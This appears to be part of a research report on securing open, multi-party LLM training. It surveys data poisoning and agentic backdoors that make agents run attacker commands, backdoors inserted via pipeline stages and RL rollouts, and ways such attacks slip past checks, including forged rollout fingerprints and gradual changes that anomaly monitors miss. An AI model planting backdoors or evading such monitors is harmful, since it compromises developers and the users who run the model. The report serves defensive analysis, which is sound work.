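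*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor, which made an agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine. Agents are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. Only the pre-training text contained poison, again 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens, and the agents then went through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

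| Weights | Trigger that occurs in the user's own request | Rare trigger that the attacker has to insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 attempts gives a higher success rate than counting single attempts. A single attempt might succeed as little as 8 per cent of the time where the reported figure is 92.7 per cent, and 0.35 per cent of the time where it is 10.5 per cent. But a widely used agent would meet a common trigger thousands of times, and the attacker might need only one success. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the poisoning, because the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model, and never produced the command on a standard set of clean shell tasks.

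Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison, using the rare trigger and one 4-billion-weight model for each amount. Success fell from 20 per cent to 0.8 per cent with a tenth as much poison, and was 1.4 per cent with a two-hundredth. The smallest amount was about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish reliably. The same volume of text is therefore much less effective when the attacker wants a specific harmful action, so the 250-document result does not extend to every backdoor.

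The evidence on model size is contradictory. Hu and colleagues' backdoors were stronger in larger models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. Their poison, also 0.1 per cent of the data, made models favour one company over a rival, shifting their preferences by 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. After clean fine-tuning, a shift of 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

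This preference may have been easier to remove because it had no trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning could act on it directly, while a backdoor stays dormant. But the product preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted had no trigger either, and they survived in models of up to 7 billion weights. Nobody has run such an experiment on a model as large as Covenant-72B, and extrapolating either trend that far would be rash.

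Later clean training does remove some backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted in a 1.7-billion-weight model during fine-tuning did not survive clean preference training. When the attacker also poisoned the preference data, the backdoor worked nearly 100 per cent of the time, with poison making up 0.5 per cent of the fine-tuning data and up to 1 per cent of the preference data. A developer that let outsiders help with one stage and ran the next on its own machines would have some protection, but the agents show that it can't rely on this.

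### Poisoned updates

Contributors to a data-parallel run send changes to the model's weights, so they don't need to teach it through text. Most experiments on poisoning through such changes come from federated learning. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) reports an early attack on a word predictor of the kind used in phone keyboards. The attacker wanted the model to suggest a chosen word whenever a user typed the beginning of a certain sentence, for example to influence opinions about a brand.

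Later results made the threat look severe. In *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022), attackers making up 0.1 per cent of participants achieved a success rate above 90 per cent on a simple task, classifying film reviews. *BackFed* (2025), a set of standard tests, included attacks on two small language models in which attackers made up 10 per cent of participants. The success rate stayed above 95 per cent for 200 rounds after the attackers stopped. One model's accuracy on clean text fell by more than 3 per cent when the attack began but then recovered, so an operator would have seen only a brief dip.

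Shejwalkar and colleagues dispute that real deployments are so exposed, at least to sabotage. Earlier papers on sabotage typically assumed that the attacker controlled 20 to 50 per cent of the participants. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1 per cent a realistic limit for attackers who can only alter the data on a device, and 0.01 per cent for those who break into the device and write the update themselves, which is much harder. The table shows the accuracy they measured on three classification tasks when the server simply averaged the updates.

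| Task | No attack | 0.1% of participants poison data | 0.01% of participants poison updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Simple defences, such as limiting the size of each update, worked even better. With them, even when attackers made up 1 per cent of contributors, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings.

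Their argument is convincing for phone keyboards, but most of its premises don't hold for a permissionless training run. One malicious participant among 20 is 5% of the total, which is 500 times the maximum share they consider realistic. They also assume that the operator has already prevented Sybil attacks, which may not be true of a run open to anonymous addresses. They didn't test backdoors, and a defence that keeps accuracy within a percentage point of normal may still let through a backdoor that doesn't affect accuracy.

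A whitelisted run resembles another case they discuss, in which up to a hundred banks or hospitals train a model together. They think poisoned updates are unlikely to be a major risk in that case, because the participants are bound by contract and professionals maintain their software. This judgement is based on incentives rather than experiments, but it supports the preference for approved contributors in *Permissionless Scaling*.

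The table also shows that attackers who manipulated updates did between 2.5 and 90 times as much damage as attackers who poisoned data, with a tenth as many attackers. Poisoned data can only produce updates that training on some data would produce, while an attacker who writes the update directly can send any numbers.

Few of these experiments used anything like a modern language model. Even in Al Mamun and colleagues' experiments on memorised secrets, for the largest models, participants trained only a small set of added weights. In October 2026, *FedGraph* still described backdoors in federated fine-tuning of large language models as underexplored. The experiments above also didn't use compressed pseudo-gradients like those Covenant-72B's contributors sent. Compression might weaken a backdoor by discarding small changes, or preserve it if the attacker's changes are among the largest, so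 the experiments' success rates don't transfer directly to such a run.

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) argues that honest participants who unknowingly hold poisoned data are a more practical threat than attackers. Covenant-72B avoided this threat by giving contributors the data to train on. A developer could do the same, and the remaining danger would come from contributors who don't use the data they receive.

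### Poisoned pipeline stages

A contributor who holds one stage of a pipeline can corrupt the activations they pass forward or the gradients they pass back. If there is only one copy of each stage, every batch passes through that contributor, and there are no parallel results to average or compare. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that the same kind of tampering can severely disrupt training when applied to activations but have almost no effect when applied to gradients, so defences designed for updates may not protect against tampering with activations.

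Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned existing models divided into stages, with trusted parties at both ends. At each training step, the attacker had a fixed probability of corrupting one randomly chosen stage, so the percentages below are shares of training steps, not of contributors. Results are given as perplexity, where lower is better.

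| Model and text | No attack | Activations, 30% of steps | Activations, 70% | Gradients, 30% | Gradients, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million weights, Wikipedia | 29.8 | 24.8 | 52.4 | 27.7 | 2,128 |
| OPT, 350 million weights, web text | 41.4 | 38.3 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights, scientific abstracts | 35.3 | 28.9 | 843 | 23.4 | 275 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights, web text | 53.4 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

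Corrupting 70 per cent of the steps usually ruined the model. Oddly, at 30 per cent the attacked model did better than the clean one in seven of the twelve tests (the table shows eight of them). Lu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They had switched off dropout, which normally reduces overfitting, so the clean models were poor and a little disruption may have helped. The experiment is good evidence that heavy sabotage works, but it provides little evidence about mild sabotage.

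The attack also isn't very serious, since a perplexity in the thousands is obvious. Finding out who caused it is harder. Lu and colleagues have each contributor keep a copy of the preceding stage's layers and repeat its calculation. If the results differ, the contributor raises an alarm, and the organiser can route the data around the suspects. With half the steps under attack, this reduced the perplexity of a 7-billion-weight model on scientific abstracts from 818 to 28. The published version, *Position* (2024), reports 100 per cent detection. That is plausible for corruption this crude, but every contributor has to hold and run two stages instead of one, which takes roughly twice the computing.

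Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, showed that controlling a single stage is also enough to insert a backdoor. They divided the 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 into four stages and gave the attacker the second, so one contributor in four was malicious. The others were fine-tuning the model on conversations about finance. The attacker never handled the text and changed only the weights of its own stage.

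By the end, the model answered 94 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with about 20 per cent after clean fine-tuning. The validation loss was almost the same as without the attack. Further safety training reduced the success rate, but only to about 60 per cent.

The attacker had an important advantage because it started with a public copy of the whole model and knew which layers it would receive. It would not have that copy if the model were unreleased, and the same is true of an attacker stealing text from activations. Ersoy and colleagues leave countermeasures to future work. The duplicate layers of Lu and colleagues should in principle expose this attacker too, since its weights would stop matching those of the duplicate, but neither group tested this.

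### Poisoned rollouts

Outsourced rollouts seem safer, because contributors send only text and a program checks whether each answer is right. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, found that this check leaves a large gap. They studied GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model gives several answers to the same question and training compares them. If answer i receives reward rᵢ, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question, its score is

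$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's score is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose six of twelve answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers score +1 and the wrong ones −1. If three of the six correct answers also contain an unwanted phrase, training reinforces the phrase along with the mathematics, because each answer has only one score.

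In the main experiments, one of four participants was malicious and the models had 1.5 billion weights. Honest participants trained on the pooled answers for 100 iterations, and Blagoev and colleagues measured how often the honest participants' models showed the unwanted behaviour. They also tested two defences. One runs each answer through the shared model and rejects it if any token was not among the 50 most likely at that point. The other uses a separate 14-billion-weight model to judge whether an answer is correct and free of malicious content, and sets the reward to zero if it isn't.

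| Unwanted behaviour | No defence | Probability check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting an irrelevant phrase | Nearly 100% within 40 iterations | Stopped | Stopped |
| Making a particular arithmetic mistake | About 90% | Not stopped | Learned at first, unlearned after iteration 50 |
| Adding an outside software library to code | Over 50% | Stopped | Stopped |
| Giving needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Not stopped | Not stopped |

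The software library is probably the most serious of these, since its owner could change its contents after the model's release. A success rate of 50 per cent would be more than enough.

The attack still worked when contributors didn't receive the correct answers, at least for the two behaviours that Blagoev and colleagues tested. Scoring answers on the developer's own machines therefore protects the scoring program but not the model. When everyone answered the same questions, a very small share of malicious participants had no effect, because honest answers to each question outnumbered the poisoned ones. When participants answered different questions, the attack's success declined very little as the malicious share fell. INTELLECT-2 was closer to the second arrangement, but its formula for assigning problems would have hindered the arithmetic attack, which relied on choosing suitable questions.

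The probability check works only if all participants use the same model, as INTELLECT-2's contributors were supposed to. It misses the arithmetic mistake because a model may assign the wrong digit a fairly high probability. A stricter check would fix the random numbers used to generate each answer and require an exactly reproducible calculation, so that a validator could repeat it and reject any answer that differed. Blagoev and colleagues expect this to be a perfect defence where exact reproduction is possible, but they didn't build it.

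The judge works with any mixture of models, but it makes many mistakes. It accepted 3.75 per cent of the answers with the inserted phrase and 1.5 per cent of those with the arithmetic mistake, and it rejected a quarter of good honest answers. A larger judge, with 32 billion weights, accepted 96 per cent of the honest answers but also 37 per cent of those with the phrase. Blagoev and colleagues suggest that it focused on the mathematics and ignored the irrelevant addition. Overlong answers defeated both defences because some honest answers are long too. A length limit would contain the damage but could cut off answers to difficult problems.

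None of the attackers knew about the defences or adapted to them, which usually makes a defence look better than it is. For developers, I conclude that checking the final answer is clearly not enough, and that verifying how the answer was generated is more promising than judging its content.

### Strangers already write the training data

Frontier developers train on web text by people they have never identified, so it may seem inconsistent to refuse anonymous contributors for fear of poisoning. Experiments on text make this a serious objection. To estimate how much poison could enter through public comments, Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of about 182,000 web pages, simulated inserting poisoned comments, and processed the pages as they would be for an open training dataset. About 0.13 per cent of all pages would have entered the dataset with a poisoned comment.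 At that rate, placing 250 poisoned documents would require comments on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automation.

An attacker could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of its text just before datasets copy it, and calculate that this would poison up to 0.27 per cent of one pre-training dataset. These figures come from estimates and simulations, since nobody should test such an attack on the live web. But 0.27 per cent is so far above the 0.00016 per cent in the 13-billion-weight experiment that the danger would remain even if the estimates were badly wrong. Anthropic's researchers helped write both that paper and the one on agents, so at least one frontier developer knows of the danger.

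A developer who already accepts this risk can't consistently refuse contributors just because they might supply a few hundred bad documents. But contributors who send updates can do much more. Someone who posts on the web has to write months in advance, without knowing whether the text will be used, when the model will train on it or how the model will respond. Contributors receive the current weights every round and can adjust their updates to them. They can also act late in the run, when little clean training remains to gradually remove a backdoor.

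A contributor could also process enough poisoned text to mount an attack. One of Covenant-72B's contributors processed 28 times as many tokens in a single round as the 250 documents contained. Averaging with 19 others would dilute the effect, and Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more poisoned examples when these were packed densely into each batch. Still, a contributor with months of access could exert far more influence than an anonymous commenter, and wouldn't have to express the attack as text.

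The most important difference is that the developer can read web text before training on it. Ordinary filters catch some poison even though they weren't designed to. Zhang and colleagues expect that filters for toxic language may detect examples of harmful answers, and that filters for improbable text may detect gibberish. Graf and colleagues found that having a model rewrite the data, which some developers do to improve its quality, removed gibberish and repetitive instructions but only about a third of the slanted claims.

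Their standard filters discarded about 94 per cent of the pages with poisoned comments, but also 93 per cent of the pages with ordinary comments. The filters were removing poor web pages and hardly distinguished poisoned pages from harmless ones. Graf and colleagues propose more specific measures, such as stripping out comments, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates.

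Even a thorough review of the training data can miss poisoning. Hu and colleagues note that the quantities of poisoned data are so small that a filter would have to catch nearly all of it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2025) taught models of up to 1.4 billion weights a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training text. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. This works however the backdoor got into the model, including through an update.

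With data parallelism, the developer can filter the text before handing it out, but with batches this large it can't work out from the update alone which text the contributor used. To check this, it would have to recompute the update, as Gorbunov and colleagues' validators do. Testing whether an update improves the model on ordinary text takes less computation but can miss a backdoor.

Like web data, rollouts arrive as text, so they are easier to inspect, and the developer can filter or reject them before they affect the weights. But they enter at a stage where developers normally select data privately and carefully, and the attacker in the main experiments supplied a quarter of the answers rather than a few documents in a million. Training also reinforces whatever earns a high reward, so a poisoned answer can have much more influence than a web page of the same length.

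## Tests of technical protections

A developer could catch every false contribution by repeating all of the contributors' work, but then it wouldn't need the contributors. Researchers have therefore looked for checks that take less computation, and these are fairly well developed. They have also looked for ways to let strangers compute with data and weights they can't read, but hiding these from a machine's owner has proved much harder.

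### Repeating the work, with a referee

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a client with little computing power check a training run. The client gives the same job to at least two contributors and accepts the result if their results match. If they differ, a referee finds the first point where the calculations diverged and repeats only that part.

To find where their results first differ, both contributors save a series of checkpoints, say 20, and send the referee a hash of each. If the hashes first differ at the eighth checkpoint, the contributors rerun the training between the seventh and eighth, saving 20 checkpoints along the way. They repeat this until they reach a single training step. Five rounds would find one bad step among DeepSeek-V3's 235,000, and the reruns add less than 6 per cent to the work. The contributors then compare hashes for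 each operation within the step. The referee recomputes the first operation that differs, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

Comparing contributors' results bit for bit works only if honest contributors get identical results, and different computers normally don't. At 32-bit floating-point precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so their results diverge.

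Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that fixes the order of arithmetic operations. On an Nvidia A100 data-centre chip, it made training a 1-billion-weight model take 67 per cent longer and fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model take 126 per cent longer. If two contributors run each job, the total computing is 3.3 and 4.5 times the ordinary amount, respectively. The overhead for a modern run would probably be higher, because the library supports only 32-bit arithmetic and large models usually train at lower, faster precisions. The library also guarantees identical results only when each contributor uses a single chip, whereas Covenant-72B expected each to use eight or more.

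The referee's verdict is reliable if at least one contributor on the job is honest. If all of them send the same false answer, the client accepts that answer because there is no dispute. Suppose an attacker runs two of 20 addresses and the organiser pairs addresses at random each round. The attacker would hold both copies of a job in one round out of 19 on average, or more than 300 times in a run as long as Covenant-72B's. Verde therefore needs a separate defence against Sybil attacks.

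A frontier developer could avoid this problem by recomputing a random sample of the updates itself, but it would still need reproducible arithmetic. Repeating the work also does not protect confidentiality, and Verde slightly weakens it because two strangers receive each piece of data instead of one.

### Proof-of-learning and its refutation

An earlier method, *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), tolerates small numerical differences, so it doesn't need exact arithmetic. The trainer keeps a record of the training data, regular checkpoints and the examples used between them. A verifier reruns some of the intervals between checkpoints and accepts the record if the resulting weights are close enough to the recorded ones. The paper argued that forging such a record would take as much computation as training the model.

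Within the year, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presented forgeries that needed less computation. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presented forgeries that worked under different verification settings and needed a fraction of the computation of the earlier ones. It concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning.

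These attacks let someone who stole a model claim to have trained it. A saboteur in a shared run could exploit the same tolerance. If the verifier accepts any result within a certain distance of the correct one, small deviations in the same direction can again add up over thousands of rounds.

### Fingerprints of rollouts

Rollouts are easier to check than updates, and INTELLECT-2's validators checked them with TOPLOC, a method described by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025). For every 32 tokens of an answer, the contributor's software takes the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, along with their positions, and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The validator runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the activations. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating, according to Jaghouar and colleagues, because a model can read all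 the tokens of an answer at once but has to write them one at a time. The fingerprints for a 10,000-token answer total about 80 kilobytes.

Ong and colleagues chose the largest activations because rounding affects them least. The validator rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 values have the wrong exponent, the part of a number that sets its approximate size. Honest contributors with different chips and software had at most 28 wrong. Those who secretly added instructions to the prompt had at least 67 wrong, and those who used a different model had at least 125. The validator classified every answer correctly in these tests, which included a model with 70 billion weights.

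A valid fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the answer, not that it generated it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a contributor could generate the answer with a small model and then run it once through the large model to get valid fingerprints. A saboteur could do the same with an answer written by hand. Like checking a fingerprint, forging one this way takes little compute because the large model only has to process a finished answer in a single pass.

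INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also checked how contributors chose their tokens. In Blagoev and colleagues' experiments, however, plausible arithmetic mistakes got past a similar check. Ong and colleagues warn that slight changes to the prompt or the weights are much harder to detect than the changes they tested, and that 8-bit arithmetic is difficult to distinguish from 16-bit.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

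A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers they used. Checking the proof takes very little work, so nobody would have to repeat the training, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing it takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists a reported time of 882 seconds for an earlier system, Kaizen, to prove a single training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million weights.

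*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the computation needed by training and proving only a small set of added weights. With the smaller of two sets, proving a step on 2,048 tokens took about 17 seconds, and a laptop could check the proof in 8 milliseconds. Each of Covenant-72B's local steps used 192 times as much text. If proving time grows in proportion, proving each step would take about 54 minutes, compared with the 40 seconds the step took to compute. Covenant-72B's contributors also changed all the weights rather than a small added set.

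Liang and colleagues prove how well a finished model scores, rather than how it was trained. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's score on it. For a model with 13 billion weights and 512 tokens of text, they add up the times of the main operations and estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds, plus about half an hour for a one-off commitment. This could help a company satisfy a regulator without handing over its weights. It is much less useful against poisoning, because a backdoored model can also score well on ordinary text.

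These proofs also protect the secrets of the party that produces them, which in a shared run is the unverified contributor. The contributor needs the data and weights to produce the proof, so the proof cannot keep them secret from the contributor.

### Watching for anomalies in a pipeline

SENTINEL, by Dolatabadi and colleagues, avoids the duplicate work in Lu and colleagues' method by placing trusted machines between the stages to look for unusual activations and gradients. These machines keep a running average for each stage:

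$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar h_t$$

Here h̄ₜ is the contributors' average activation at step t, and β is 0.9. The trusted machines compare each contributor's output with the running average in four ways, such as counting the values with the opposite sign. They flag any output that lies well outside the normal range. They exclude a contributor after five flags, but erase one flag after 100 clean steps in a row.

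The trusted machines are cheap because they don't need graphics chips. One test used 32 of them for 128 contributors, which adds about 3 per cent to the cost of the contributors' machines at the cloud prices Dolatabadi and colleagues quote.

The paper's introduction reports F1 scores consistently above 90 per cent. F1 combines the share of banned contributors who were malicious with the share of malicious contributors who were banned. The detailed results are less even:

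| Attack | Model and contributors | F1 | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending zeros as activations | 0.6 billion weights, 128 contributors | 100% | 3.81 | 3.82 |
| A mixture of attacks, on three datasets | 0.6 billion weights, 128 contributors | 87–90% | 3.78–3.83 | 3.78–3.84 |
| A mixture of attacks on activations | 4 billion weights, 176 contributors | 80% | 3.71 | 3.67 |
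| Flipping random signs in gradients | 0.6 billion weights, 128 contributors | 0% | 3.94–3.99 | 3.82 |

SENTINEL clearly stops the worst attacks. Without it, sending zeros raised the loss to 11.76. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attacks it misses do little harm, and they prove that the harm is limited in proportion to the detection threshold. But the increase in loss to 3.99 in the last row is not small. By the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted, making up for it would take about 2.4 times as much computing, although the formula may not apply well to such short runs.

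SENTINEL also needs an honest majority in every stage and a warm-up period with only honest contributors, which lasted 1,000 steps in these tests. False alarms increased once more than 60 per cent of the attackers acted at the same time. Dolatabadi and colleagues do not cover backdoors. The attacker in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment changed one stage gradually, and a running average would probably adjust to such changes instead of flagging them.

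Pluralis, the company behind SENTINEL, has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with the public, using more than 1,700 consumer graphics chips. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes that system's verification as a weak check that contributors were running the right code. SENTINEL's good results therefore come from experiments in which the researchers carried out the attacks themselves.

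### Hiding data from the machine that processes it

Secure aggregation doesn't help a frontier developer here, because it hides only what contributors send back.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O] + \delta$$

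Under differential privacy, small values of ε and δ mean that the trained model would have been almost equally likely without any one training record. Developers achieve this by limiting each record's effect on the gradient and adding noise, but the noise makes the model worse. Google trained VaultGemma (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model, this way from the start, and it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

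Noise that hides individual records could limit attacks like the one by Al Mamun and colleagues, which extracts secrets from other participants' records. It wouldn't conceal a data recipe, because the share of computer code in a mixture, for example, depends on millions of records, and noise that hides any one of them barely affects it. Contributors who receive text to train on can also read it directly.

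Homomorphic encryption comes closest to what a developer would want, because an unverified contributor could do the work without seeing the data or the weights. The contributor's machine calculates with encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the owner of the key can read. Long and colleagues considered cryptographic methods for keeping weights private and rejected them because the overhead would be prohibitive at scale.

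### Sealed hardware

Confidential computing tries to do the same with special chips. The processor encrypts a job's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. It also signs an attestation, a statement that identifies the running code and confirms that the protection is on. A developer would check this before sending any data or weights. Nvidia has offered the feature for AI since its H100 chip. Phala, a company that sells such computing, measured a slowdown of less than 7 per cent for most queries to models of up to 70 billion weights. Its tests did not cover training.

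Low overhead makes hardware-based protection the most attractive way to hide data and weights, but in 2025 several groups broke it with physical attacks. In an attack called TEE.fail, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix inserted a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Because the encryption always produced the same output for the same data at the same address, they could work out secret keys, including keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, even to software that relies on Nvidia's protected mode. Another attack, Battering RAM, used a $50 device on an older type of memory.

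Intel and AMD, whose processors the researchers attacked, exclude physical attacks from the threats their protection covers. That is reasonable for a guarded data centre, where an attacker would have to get past the staff and open a server unnoticed. An unverified contributor owns the machine and can spend months attacking it in private. Sealed hardware therefore gives useful protection to a developer renting chips from a known company, but not much to one sending its weights to strangers.

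### Splitting the model so that nobody can assemble it

Pluralis wants contributors to train a model together without any of them ending up with a copy. Its *Article 2* rules out data parallelism because every contributor would hold all the weights. Pipeline parallelism is better because each contributor holds only one stage of the model, but an attacker can still collect the stages by rejoining repeatedly. Long and colleagues therefore try to make stages collected at different times unusable together.

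A model of two stages, each with a single weight, illustrates the method. The first stage multiplies its input by 3 and the second by 2, so the whole model multiplies by 6. The first stage picks a random number, such as 5, and multiplies its weight by it, while the second stage divides its weight by the same number. The weights become 15 and 0.4, and the model still multiplies by 6. If the next random number is 2, the weights become 30 and 0.2. An attacker who copied the first stage at the beginning and the second at the end would have weights of 3 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.6 rather than 6.

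In a real model, the random number is an invertible matrix T. The first stage's output weights V and the second stage's input weights U change as follows:

$$V \to VT, \qquad U \to T^{-1}U$$

Both stages then discard T. An attacker who knows the latest matrix can still match stages that are one change apart. To assemble a transformer, the attacker therefore has to hold every stage within three consecutive time steps. If the attacker controls a share p of the machines, and each of S stages has R copies, the chance of success within T time steps is about

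$$(T-2)(3pR)^{S}$$

as long as 3pR is small. The next table gives the exact values under the same assumptions, for twenty stages, ten copies of each and 500 time steps.

| Attacker's share of the machines | Chance of a usable model without the matrices | With the matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 87% | Practically zero |
| 1% | Practically certain | One in a billion |
| 5% | Practically certain | 98% |

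The protection works very well against an attacker with 1 per cent of the machines but hardly at all against one with 5 per cent. It weakens as the number of copies of each stage grows, and with a hundred copies, an attacker needs only half a per cent of the machines for a 96 per cent chance of defeating it. These figures assume the organiser reassigns machines at random at every step. Long and colleagues recommend keeping contributors in the same stage and making newcomers wait, which would help considerably. Even so, the protection depends on nobody controlling a modest share of the machines under different names, and a permissionless run can't easily rule that out.

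An attacker could also repair the mismatched stages by training them further. When Long and colleagues tried this on a 1-billion-weight model, it took about 60 per cent of the computing needed to train an equally good model from scratch. Long had set a stricter standard in 2024, when he defined unextractable models as ones that nobody could extract for less than the full cost of training. A 40 per cent saving in computing would be very useful to a rival company, but it wouldn't help people who can't afford a large run in the first place, who are the ones Pluralis mainly needs to deter.

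An attacker can also take a shortcut if the same text passes through the model at two different times. The activations at a boundary between stages, X and X′, are then related by X′ = XT̂, where T̂ combines all the matrices applied in between. An attacker with both sets of activations can solve for T̂ and match the stages with almost no computation. Long and colleagues consider identical inputs impractical to obtain and easy to prevent.

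Changing the matrices every 100 steps added 1.6 per cent to training time and did not affect the final loss of models with up to 1.5 billion weights. However, all the tests were simulations on one machine, and they used the Muon optimiser, whose steps aren't affected by this kind of matrix. The method wouldn't work unchanged in a run like Covenant-72B, which used AdamW, because the matrices would alter that optimiser's steps.

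### Leaving data with its owner

Some projects avoid sending data to other people's machines. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, lets organisations improve a shared model with data they want to keep private. Each organisation downloads a public model, freezes it, and trains an additional block of weights, called an expert, on its own data. It sends back only the expert. The combined model selects which experts to use for each token, and an organisation can withdraw its expert later. The institute tested models of up to 37 billion weights, with 20 billion in use at a time, and reported an average improvement of 41 per cent over the public model alone. The AI Alliance's Project Tapestry (2026) also leaves data with its owners.

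This arrangement needs no fast connection, because the organisations train independently and send their weights once. It also suits a publisher or hospital with valuable data. But whoever assembles the model receives a large block of weights and can't inspect the training data or repeat the training to check it. The attacker in Ersoy and colleagues' work planted a backdoor by controlling only one stage in four, and controlling an expert gives an attacker similar scope. An anonymous contributor may have nothing to lose, unlike a known partner, who has a reputation to protect and can sign a contract.

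Strangers usually have computing power to offer, not unique data. To use that computing power, a frontier developer would have to send them its own data, and FlexOlmo doesn't make sending it any safer.

### Combining the protections

Some of these methods work well together. Dolatabadi and colleagues ran SENTINEL with Krum and another robust averaging rule, and it still protected training against mixed attacks, with F1 scores of 87 and 83 per cent. Combining SENTINEL with Long and colleagues' random matrices would take extra work, because the matrices change the activations that SENTINEL monitors. SENTINEL's trusted machines would have to apply the same matrices to their running averages.

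Unreliable home connections make exact repetition hard. In Pluralis's public run, as Snewin reports, some contributors averaged with only a tenth of their peers, so honest contributors' copies of the same stage ended up with different weights. A referee would need a record of every incomplete exchange to tell a dropped connection from sabotage.

For a frontier developer, the most promising combination is to use sealed hardware in known data centres, rerun a random sample of the work on its own chips, and reduce traffic with DiLoCo or a similar method. This would address all four reasons for refusal in the table fairly well, but only by excluding strangers. If the developer admits strangers, it can check their work quite thoroughly, especially rollouts, but it has no comparable way to stop them from copying what it sends.

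| Protection | Strangers see training signals or weights | Strangers corrupt the model | The lead in data is lost | Slow connections | Combines with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating work (Verde) | No help | Strong, if one contributor per job is honest | Slightly worse, since more people receive the data | No help, and at least doubles the computing | Sealed hardware, Sybil defences |
| Rollout fingerprints (TOPLOC) | No help | Partial: confirms the model, not who wrote the answer | No help, though rollouts don't require sending pre-training data | Adds very little traffic | Checks on token choice, judge models |
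| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | No help | Strong in principle, far too slow at present | No help | No help, and proving takes much longer than training | Sybil defences |
| Anomaly detection (SENTINEL) | No help | Good against disruption, untested against backdoors | No help | Little effect | Robust averaging |
| Differential privacy | Hides single records only | Makes false updates harder to spot | No help | No help | Secure aggregation |
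| Homomorphic encryption | Strong in principle | No help by itself | Strong in principle | Makes them worse | Proofs of correct computation |
| Sealed hardware | Good in a guarded data centre, weak in a stranger's home | The same | The same | Little effect | Nearly every check on work |
| Unextractable weights | Protects weights if no attacker has more than a small share of the machines | No help | No help | Little effect | SENTINEL, with changes |
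| Separate experts (FlexOlmo) | Every partner receives the public model | No help | Protects the partner's data, not the developer's | Solves the problem | Contracts with known partners |

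## Records of training runs open to outside contributors

Researchers have tried most of these protections only in their own experiments. The organisers of real shared runs have relied on simpler checks, and some have done little more than choose who could join. The table covers eight runs that come up in discussions of training over the internet, as they stood in December 2026.

| Run | Weights | Who could join | What contributors received | How organisers checked contributions |
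|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Approved contributors | The whole model and training text | By approving contributors in advance |
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Anyone | The whole model, problems and the scoring program | Activation fingerprints and checks on token choice |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | Approved contributors | The whole model and training text | By approving contributors in advance |
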